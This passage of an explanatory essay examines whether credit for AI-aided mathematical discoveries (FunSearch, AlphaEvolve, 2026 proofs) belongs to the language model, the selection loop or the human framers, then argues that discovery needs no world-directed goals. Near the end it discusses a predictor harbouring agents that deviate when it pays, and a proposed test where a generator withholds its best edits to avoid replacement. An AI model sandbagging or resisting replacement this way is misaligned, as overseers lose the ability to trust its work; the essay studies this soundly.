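|---|---|---|---|---|---|
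| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
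| Smallest triangle among 11 points | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because a computer can evaluate many independent programs at once.

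The results were similar outside mathematics, where both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that call for fast approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that improving the search space, the evaluation and the knowledge in the prompt will help more than making the search procedure more elaborate.

These results count against the selection account, at least on tasks like these. They are weaker evidence about whether the novelty came from the people or the language model, because every method used models from the same family. The simple methods also involved some selection, since each program could run for up to five minutes and carry out its own numerical search, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode.

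The comparison has other limits. Running all three methods cost more than $70 each time, so the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and luck may explain some of the differences. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown but probably much larger, and its developers gave it more advice. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which proposes a rival search method, reports that the simple baselines do not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any of the areas that Gideoni and colleagues tested. It also finds that they do worse in the three areas it examines itself. The evidence supports calling the baselines competitive, but it does not show that elaborate search is useless.

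The kissing number is the clearest exception to the idea that all methods reach similar results. Sequential sampling found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, both far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues note that language models often write out the arrangement directly and, at least at first, do not extend known constructions. AlphaEvolve may have done better because of its budget or search procedure. The scoring may also have differed. AlphaEvolve's developers scored the overlap among a fixed number of spheres, while Gideoni and colleagues appear to have scored the number of spheres itself. If so, the exception may partly support the view that the people who framed the problems supplied the novelty.

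A smaller experiment in the same study measured the effect of hints. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles includes the best known result, along with advice to place circles at the corners and edges and to use a standard numerical optimiser. The winning program that Lange and colleagues published uses both ideas, which makes it less surprising that ShinkaEvolve needed only about 150 programs to find it. ShinkaEvolve reached the published result in all three new runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a prompt that contained little advice. This is only suggestive, because even if the prompts made no difference, four successes in six runs would include all three runs with the standard prompt one time in five.

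The same advice made the simple methods worse. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, the score for independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and the score for sequential sampling fell from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect the prompt's authors wrote it to correct mistakes ShinkaEvolve tends to make. If they are right, the advice drew on what the system had done in earlier runs.

### Changing the formulation of the uncertainty inequality

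All four methods in the table reached the same value, 0.3521, on the uncertainty inequality. This suggested to Gideoni and colleagues that the search space contained nothing better, so they changed the space.

The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform, which describes how f breaks down into waves. A(f) is the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For symmetric functions that meet certain conditions at zero, A(f) times the same distance for the Fourier transform cannot be arbitrarily small. The goal is to find how small this product can be, and every suitable function gives an upper limit on the answer.

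The standard approach uses functions of the form

f(x) = Σ_n α_n · H_{4n}(√(2π) · x) · e^(−πx²),

where the H_{4n} are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, and the search chooses the coefficients α_n so that f(0) = 0. Such a function is its own Fourier transform, so one calculation covers both. Earlier mathematicians had used four terms and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve's developers kept the four terms, and the system lowered the value to 0.3521.

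Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. By these rounded figures, changing the formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had within the old one.

Some improvement was to be expected, because the larger space contains every function in the smaller one. For the same reason, restricting the space can lower the score. When the researchers banned circles with a radius above 0.1 from the 26-circle problem, all three methods reached 2.514, compared with 2.632 to 2.636 without the ban. It is more informative that very different search methods got the same result in each version of the uncertainty inequality, so on this problem the result depended on the formulation and hardly at all on the search method.

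According to Georgiev and colleagues, mathematicians had already done much better than the new value of 0.3482. They had reached 0.32831 by using another family of polynomials and choosing the places where the function touches zero without crossing it. When Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve this formulation, it reached about 0.3216 with 12 such places, whereas it had reached only 0.3521 with the four-term formula.

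The best value, 0.3102, still comes from unpublished work by mathematicians. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that AlphaEvolve might need yet another set-up to match it, given the shape of the function the mathematicians propose. The large gains on this problem came from new representations, all of which people devised.

### What the framers did not know

An opponent can reply that the people who set up these problems did not know the answers. Setting up a problem means specifying what would count as an answer, which people can do without any idea of what the answer looks like. The definition of a cap set does determine how large the largest one is, but if that were enough to earn credit for finding it, whoever first posed the problem would deserve the credit for every later solution.

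The people who frame a problem may not even know whether their set-up can produce a good solution. Davis himself points out that FunSearch works only if the loop can reach a priority function that makes the skeleton build a good solution, and he doubts that people could often be confident of this beforehand. Even after people had fixed the skeleton and score for cap sets in eight dimensions, very few runs reached 512 points.

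Romera-Paredes and colleagues' comparison with a conventional solver is a more direct test. In some runs they gave the solver extra constraints that the mathematician Fred Tyrrell had devised for admissible sets. He had based them on smaller examples, informal arguments and what he called "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". The researchers used three sets of these constraints and counted the best result from any of them.

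With this help, the solver completed the set with n = 11 and w = 7 but failed on the larger set with n = 12 and w = 7, which FunSearch completed without any such constraints. So human insight into the problem, combined with a powerful standard search, did not match FunSearch.

In this comparison, Romera-Paredes and colleagues do not report giving the solver the symmetry they found in FunSearch's program. That restriction would have made the solver's problem much smaller, and the solver might then have completed I(15,10) as well. If it had, people could argue that the right formulation mattered more than the loop for the larger sets, although researchers would still have learned that formulation from FunSearch.

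AlphaEvolve sometimes improves on known constructions without hints. Georgiev and colleagues tried it on the problem of sliding n thin triangles, which point in different directions, over one another so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, with no expert advice, AlphaEvolve needed only five to ten rounds to find arrangements that covered less area than a well-known construction by Uri Keich.

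But when the researchers asked for a rule that worked for any n, the constructions AlphaEvolve found on its own were worse than Keich's for large n. It made progress after they suggested his construction as a starting point. The researchers' knowledge mattered much more for finding a general rule than for finding individual arrangements.

### Dividing the credit

FunSearch failed to complete I(15,10) when random changes replaced the language model, when it ran without evolution, and when it ran without the skeleton. Supporters of each account can therefore cite a failure that followed from removing the part they favour. These failures show that the search needed all three parts, but they cannot each show that the missing part was the source of the novelty.

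To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a project has three parts: a language model, a selection procedure and a set-up. With crude versions of all three, it finds a set of 90 points, and improving only one or two parts leaves the result at 90. With good versions of all three, it finds a set of 100. The table shows how many of the ten extra points each part seems to contribute under different comparisons.

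| Comparison | Model | Selection | Set-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one part of the good system crude | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Improve one part of the crude system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve the model, then selection, then the set-up | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average over all six orders of improvement | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 10 |

Removal experiments correspond to the first row, where the three contributions add up to three times the actual gain. The third row adds up correctly, but whichever part comes last gets all the credit. The average in the last row, called the Shapley value in game theory, avoids both problems. But it gives equal shares whenever the result needs all three parts, even if one took years of original work and anyone could download another for free. It measures how much the result depends on each part, not how much of the new idea came from it.

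The answer also depends on what replaces the missing part. Suppose that replacing the model with random changes brings the result back to 90, but a rival language model still reaches 99. The original model then adds ten points over random changes but only one over its rival. FunSearch's results follow this pattern, since random changes did far worse than Codey while StarCoder did only slightly worse. The measured contribution of selection also depends on the comparison. Removing evolution made FunSearch's results much worse, but on many of the problems that Gideoni and colleagues tried, simple sampling could replace ShinkaEvolve's selection procedure with little or no loss in performance.

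To test the framing in the same way, researchers could have several mathematicians independently frame the same open problem, each with the same system and budget. If most of their runs reached similar results, the framing would look as replaceable as the language model in FunSearch. If only one mathematician's framing led to a discovery, that person would have a much stronger claim to it.

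## New mathematics from models working without a scoring loop

In 2026, language models produced important new mathematics without a skeleton, an evaluator or a database of earlier programs. A person described a problem in words, and the model wrote a proof. These results are a rough test of what happens when the whole scoring loop is removed. If the novelty came from selection by an external score, or from people writing a careful evaluator and skeleton for each problem, models working without these should have added little to what mathematicians already knew.

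A proof is harder to score than a cap set. A program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows in a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But the result is only yes or no, which gives the search little basis for selecting the failed attempts that came closest.

Some counterexamples have the same property. In July 2026, a short social media post announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an article in The Conversation about how the post led mathematicians to rethink AI. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). It states that if a certain determinant of the map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, the map has an inverse also made of polynomials. Over the complex numbers, a counterexample is a map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same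 point. A computer can check both conditions quickly, but there is no obvious way to tell how close a failed candidate came.

A proof checker also doesn't test whether a proof is new. In late 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124, a conjecture in number theory open for almost 30 years, and had written the proof in Lean. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案* (2025), the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on Erdős's problems, said that the solution was fairly short and easy and might have been in the training data.

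### The unit distance problem

The suspicion of copying is much weaker for a result OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points.

Choosing a different distance as the unit gives more pairs. In a grid of whole-number points, the distance 5 occurs in 12 directions, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking a large grid by a factor of five therefore gives nearly 6n pairs at distance 1. Erdős chose distances that occur in as many directions as possible and got n^(1+c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the average number of points at distance 1 from a given point grows more slowly than any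 fixed positive power of n. Noga Alon, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), calls this the common belief and gives n^(4/3) as the order of the best known upper bound.

OpenAI reported that an internal general-purpose reasoning model had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of point sets. For some fixed δ > 0, each set of n points in this family has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance one. The argument used class field towers, a tool from algebraic number theory that mathematicians had developed for different purposes. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and explained it in a companion paper. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), one of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the argument to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a human had submitted it.

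OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, that it found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model. So Erdős posed the problem and OpenAI chose to try it. The account does not give the number of attempts, but it lists five later papers by other mathematicians that build on the work, including one that disproves a related conjecture about sums and products of real numbers. Because it has been useful to other mathematicians, the disproof has a stronger claim to contain a new idea than any of AlphaEvolve's constructions.

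*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the discovery with a more elaborate procedure, in which many copies of a language model work on one problem and pass partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system ran for 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The draft works toward a bound but is not yet a proof of it, and the researchers, who already knew the answer, may have unintentionally steered the run. If the rediscovery is genuine, a publicly known model could get close to the idea with help from an outer loop that kept useful work without scoring it numerically.

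### A tile discovered by an amateur

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better with an expert user. A result from September 2026 suggests that a model can also do well without one. Ioannis Tsiokos, a software developer in Athens, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a single three-dimensional shape whose copies can fill space, but never in a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had found a connected shape of this kind for the plane in 2022 and were still looking for a simple one in three dimensions.

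The model's answer is a cube missing a piece, with bumps and dimples that control how copies fit together. The copies can only combine into larger versions of the same shape, which can only combine into still larger ones, and this endless hierarchy prevents the pattern from repeating. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Tsiokos says that Astra found the tile and that he understood only "the intuitive geometric argument of the proof". He chose the problem, but he was not well equipped to supply the mathematics or grade partial progress.

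Chaim Goodman-Strauss, one of the discoverers of the 2022 tile, rewrote the core of the 61-page argument in eight pages, and Felix Flicker of Bristol University wrote a separate analysis. Goodman-Strauss acknowledged the discovery but complained that nobody could readily understand or check the original paper. Quanta Magazine does not report how many prompts or attempts Tsiokos needed, so he may have selected among answers. But he clearly contributed less than the experts who gave AlphaEvolve skeletons, scores and hints.

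### Hundreds of results from thousands of problems

It is hard to tell from single successes how often a model fails. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra, on subjects from sphere packing to group theory. It estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised each argument in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not reported how many other problems it had tried without success.

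Earlier in the year, OpenAI had used a cleaner design, in which outsiders chose the problems and the company could not drop the ones its model failed on. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes running an internal model on all ten problems in a challenge set by leading mathematicians.

In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had faced roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the published success rate is about 9 per cent. The true rate could be higher because, as Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) explains, OpenAI's staff chose the results that seemed most important to them. It could also be lower if some of the proofs are wrong.

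OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, there was hardly any selection among attempts at the same problem. Choosing the best results from 4,000 problems makes the model look more capable than it is on a typical problem, but it does not help the model write any of the proofs.

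The claim is hard to check because, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI withheld the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. The article quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating claims about "one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified" until others can use the model. Two of the best-known results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, were exceptions to the usual procedure, so the hardest problems may have needed more than one prompt.

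Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, and OpenAI accepts that some of the others could contain errors. Mathematicians had not yet assessed most of the collection when it appeared.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year involved much more human guidance. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula that goes back to Gauss gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which here is 1,000.

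On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with an internal version of Claude, the company's language model. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, certified the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several proof checkers confirmed the proof itself.

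Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that another team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also called it correct. Alpöge says his argument also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis, but the joint certificate covers only the classical one.

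The proof is therefore formally verified, but mathematicians do not yet understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that understanding the proof will be arduous. The institute has not awarded its $1 million prize for a solution. The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

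Most of what is known about how the proof was found comes from Alpöge's statement, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found a corresponding situation in the full problem. Sergei Stepanov's older argument proves a version of the hypothesis for functions instead of whole numbers. It relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says Claude made dozens of comparable contributions and "far outpaced" him near the end.

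The statement describes about six weeks of work but does not count failed attempts. There was at least one earlier failure, in which Anthropic asked Claude to attack the hypothesis and obtained a different result about the zeta function as a by-product. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a partial result, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls an important stepping stone. The proof thus came from cumulative work by a mathematician, at least one model, and perhaps a rival company's model. Nobody had a score for how close they were to a proof, so Alpöge had to judge which ideas were promising.

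### Selection inside training

The 2026 models worked without an external scoring loop, but scoring had probably shaped them beforehand. A reasoning model starts as an imitation-trained model. Its developers then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as an equation with a known solution. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training adjusts its parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. In its simplest form the update is

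θ ← θ + η · ∇ E[R],

where θ stands for the parameters, R is the score of an attempt, E[R] is the average score and η sets the size of the step.

Reinforcement learning, like FunSearch, has a generator, an evaluator and a preference for high scores. A successful program in FunSearch affects only later prompts in the same run, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model itself, which can then use what it has learned on new problems. A model trained this way draws on an enormous number of earlier scored attempts even when it answers a single prompt.

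According to the web essay on Campbell's theory, knowledge comes from earlier trial and error, and this is literally true of what a reasoning model learns from reinforcement. People also contribute to this training by choosing the problems and writing the programs that check the answers.

A reasoning model can also try an approach, find a mistake and start again within a single answer. In three hours of thinking, it could do this many times. A model working without an external loop may therefore still use trial and error, and it is difficult to know how much without the full record of its reasoning.

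### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes a model use existing abilities more reliably, the 2026 discoveries may already have been within reach of the imitation-trained models underneath. If it creates new abilities, selection during training deserves more of the credit. Researchers have tried to settle this by measuring *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

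pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves them, while pass@k for large k measures how many it can solve at all.

A model's pass@1 can rise while its pass@100, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 100 attempts, falls. Suppose an imitation-trained model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@100 has fallen from about 82 to 50 per cent.

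In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when both had a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the training they studied makes a model reason well more often but doesn't give it new kinds of reasoning, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve.

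One reply is that when k is large, a model can succeed by lucky guessing. In the American competition AIME, a common test for language models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked some of the original models' solutions to hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning among them, so guessing is not the full explanation.

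Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a small model trained for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weak. On some mathematics tests, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, the training did not widen the range of problems the model could solve.

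A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle write any proof without further training. But training can make a proof likely enough for the model to produce it in a realistic number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps, and the original model can do each one but gets it right only half the time. It will complete the proof about once in 10^30 attempts, which is too rare to happen in practice. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99 per cent, the model will complete the proof in about 37 per cent of attempts.

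For long proofs, then, making existing abilities more reliable can amount to a new ability. The 2025 experiments show that pass@1 can exaggerate what reinforcement learning adds. But they mostly used short problems and models far smaller than those behind the 2026 results, so they cannot establish that an imitation-trained model could have disproved Erdős's conjecture.

### Training on a single problem

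TTT-Discover combines a scoring loop with reinforcement learning by training a model on the one problem to be solved. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, applied it to gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. In each of a run's 50 steps, the model produces 512 attempts, starting from promising earlier solutions, and the system scores them and updates the model's parameters. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500.

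Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which is the wrong aim when people need only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover instead maximises

J = log E[e^(βR)],

where a larger β gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose that one strategy always scores 0.9, while another scores 1 in one attempt out of 100 and 0 in the rest. The first has by far the better average, but J favours the second once β exceeds about 46. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust β during the run, because a large value makes the early stages unstable and a small one has too little effect later.

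The system chooses starting points by the same logic. It rates an earlier solution by the best result that has come from it, not the average, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, TTT-Discover reached 0.380876, compared with 0.380927 for the best human result and 0.380924 for AlphaEvolve. It also cut the best human running time for a piece of code on one type of chip from 4,531 to 2,198 microseconds. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report results for every problem they tried and claim a new record on almost all of them. They also ran an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with the same model and number of attempts, but its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answers, which biases that comparison in favour of TTT-Discover.

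These results suggest that changing the model is better than only changing its prompts, but Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* They kept TTT-Discover's search procedure but froze the model's parameters and gave the model a written memory. One part of the memory holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other holds ideas that have raised the score, which the model adapts to other programs. The frozen model writes and updates both parts itself.

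The table compares the frozen model, the model trained on the problem and the frozen model with a memory.

| Model and method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, frozen | 0.380957 | 1.505242 | 0.944771 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.380932 | 1.50525 | 0.9472 |
| Qwen3-8B, frozen with memory | 0.380927 | 1.504329 | 0.949248 |
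| gpt-oss-120b, frozen | 0.380945 | 1.505966 | 0.953682 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| gpt-oss-120b, frozen with memory | 0.380862 | 1.502745 | 0.960784 |

The memory gave the best result in all six comparisons, and in three more within a similar system called ThetaEvolve. It also used less than a fifth of the computation that training did. With a memory, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the much larger frozen gpt-oss model on two of the three problems.

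The margins are small, and Liu and colleagues took the trained models' scores from the original papers instead of rerunning the models, so differences in luck or set-up could account for some of the advantage. Even so, a model apparently can benefit from the lessons of a run without absorbing them into its parameters. The system needs to store the lessons somewhere, but written notes may work as well as parameters. This supports the selection account more than it supports any particular kind of training. The comparison provides little evidence about how much people contributed, since people had prepared the problem and scoring objective for every method.

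### What the missing records leave open

An independent advisory group of mathematicians set up by OpenAI urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing resources behind each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. For its 372 families of results, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Full disclosure is possible on a smaller scale. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes how the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, who reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem, labelled every paragraph of his paper as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts.

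Without such records, nobody can say how much of a result came from the original imitation training, how much from reinforcement learning and how much from trial and error during the answer. The most useful experiment, which only OpenAI can run, would be to give its model from before reinforcement learning many attempts at each of the company's 4,000 problems. If that version solved most of the same problems, much of the success would be due to imitation training.

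The records are good enough to show that the selection account is wrong if it means that discovery requires an external loop with a numerical score. The unit distance disproof and the Riemann proof had no obvious score to improve, and outside mathematicians or independent checkers have confirmed both. The account remains plausible if it also includes selection during training and within the model's own reasoning. This broader version is harder to test because that selection leaves no database of programs for others to study.

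The language model has a stronger claim to credit here than in FunSearch, because the unit distance result depended on connecting distant parts of mathematics, and no evaluator or skeleton guided the model towards class field towers. But these models were no longer trained only to imitate human text, so their success does not show that learning to predict it is enough for discoveries of this kind.

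These cases weaken the framing account, as a general explanation, more than they weaken the other accounts. For the tile and the unit distance problem, people supplied a question that mathematicians had already asked, and there is no sign that they supplied the main idea. The Riemann proof is different, because Alpöge says he chose the approach and found the setting in which it could work. It is unknown whether Claude would have found that setting without him.

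## The case that discovery needs no goals about the world

Whichever account of the novelty is right, none of FunSearch's parts seems to have had goals about the world. This observation is the basis of an argument that discovery does not require world-directed goals:

1. FunSearch produced new mathematics, such as the 512-point cap set.
2. Developers had trained its generator only to predict text and code that people wrote.
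3. Its scoring objective referred only to a formal object.
4. No part of the system represented states of the world outside the task and preferred some of them to others.
5. A system can therefore discover something new without world-directed goals.

The first and third premises are secure. The second is best documented for StarCoder, which helped FunSearch beat the earlier bound on the cap set capacity. Novikov and colleagues describe FunSearch's models as trained solely on code, but Codey's training also included ordinary text. This hardly affects the argument, because a model that learns to predict prose is also learning to imitate.

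The fourth premise, that the system does not rank possible states of the world and pick its outputs accordingly, is the most open to doubt. The premise is compatible with the fact that a language model's parameters encode many facts about the world, because it concerns only how the system picks outputs. The evidence for it is indirect. As far as is known, nobody had rewarded the generator for real-world outcomes, its prompt contained almost nothing about the purpose of the task, and its output was one short function.

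Training a model to predict does not strictly rule out goals. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an idealised predictor might contain them. Such a predictor's hypotheses include every process that could have produced its data, and some of those processes could contain agents that predict accurately until they can gain something by deviating. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger notes that the argument relies on a limit no computer can reach, and considers it an open question whether anything similar would happen in practice. Goals of this kind seem a remote possibility in a code model from 2023.

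The conclusion would hold even if the fourth premise were false for language models. Igor Kaporin used nonlinear least squares to find his scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices, and nobody thinks that a numerical fitting method has goals about the world. So it was already possible to find new mathematics with ordinary software that has no such goals. FunSearch adds a method that people can apply to many different problems.

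The people on these projects had goals about the world. They chose the problems, paid for the computers and decided when to stop. If they count as part of the system, the fourth premise is false. Novikov and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for AlphaEvolve, in which people define "What?" and the system works out "How?". Supporters of the argument can accept this, since they want a system that makes discoveries while people keep the goals.

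### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve under the three tests

The table applies the three tests for a world-directed goal to FunSearch and to three uses of AlphaEvolve: whether the system's target refers to the world, whether the system chooses outputs for their predicted effects outside the task, and whether it uses means outside the channel it was given.

| System and task | Does the score refer to the world? | Does it choose outputs for effects outside the task? | Does it act outside its channel? |
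|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch, cap sets | no | no sign of it | no |
| AlphaEvolve, mathematical constructions | no | no sign of it | no |
| AlphaEvolve, data-centre scheduling | partly, through a simulator and real records | no sign of it | no |
| AlphaEvolve, code for training Gemini | yes, running time on real chips | no sign of it, but it may predict running times | no |

AlphaEvolve's engineering work makes the first test harder to apply, because it shows that a score computed in a simulation can still stand for something people want in the world. In Google's data centres, a machine may run out of memory while much of its processor is idle. AlphaEvolve developed a short function that compares a job's needs with a machine's free processor capacity and memory and returns a priority for that machine. The function was scored on simulated machines, but it now runs throughout Google's data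 centres, where it recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources.

The function had limited influence because it only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already found able to run the job. Even a bad function could not send a job to an unsuitable machine.

The work on Gemini passes the first test. Training a large model involves multiplying enormous matrices, which the software splits into tiles that fit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for rules that choose the tile sizes, scoring each by its running time on real chips. The rule it found made this part of the code 23 per cent faster on average than the experts' rule did, and shortened Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

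The second test is also less clear in this case. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the generator recommends a larger neural network because the change should improve performance, so the generator can make predictions about how an edit will affect the score. When the score is a running time, such a prediction is about a physical effect, but that effect is the task's own target. To pass the test, the generator would have to choose tile sizes for a further purpose, such as making later versions of Gemini more capable.

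In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models proposed code that makes Gemini models cheaper to train. Google's engineers chose that task, checked the result and put it into use, which explains the behaviour more simply than such a purpose would. A system with that purpose might do something similar, and writers on AI risk often list self-improvement among the aims that many different goals would lead an agent to adopt.

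An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving the generator a reason to accept a lower score. For example, the prompt could state that Google will replace the current model as soon as training becomes 5 per cent faster. A generator that aimed to keep the current model in use might withhold its best edits, whereas one that pursued only the score would not. Novikov and colleagues report no such test, which is understandable in a paper about performance.

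### Drexler's bounded services

The idea of getting the benefits of advanced AI without goal-directed agents predates FunSearch. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that very capable AI could consist of many separate services instead of a single agent with lasting goals. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources.

Drexler's main example is translation. The system receives a text, returns a translation, and stops. Knowledge of psychology, history or chemistry would improve its translations, so a good system might know a great deal about the world. Optimising it for quality and efficiency would direct all its computation to the text, because any other use would be wasteful. He concludes that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour.

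Drexler supports this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. He points out that the thesis applies equally to modest goals, though people often cite it to warn that a highly intelligent system could have a terrible one. Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help a system whose goal concerns the indefinite future, but they would only hinder one that has to translate a page.

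FunSearch fits this description well, since each call to its generator produces one function and then ends. AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini fits another of Drexler's predictions, that AI will speed up AI research by automating many separate tasks, without any single agent that rewrites itself. In his model, agents are one possible product of such research, but the research doesn't depend on them.

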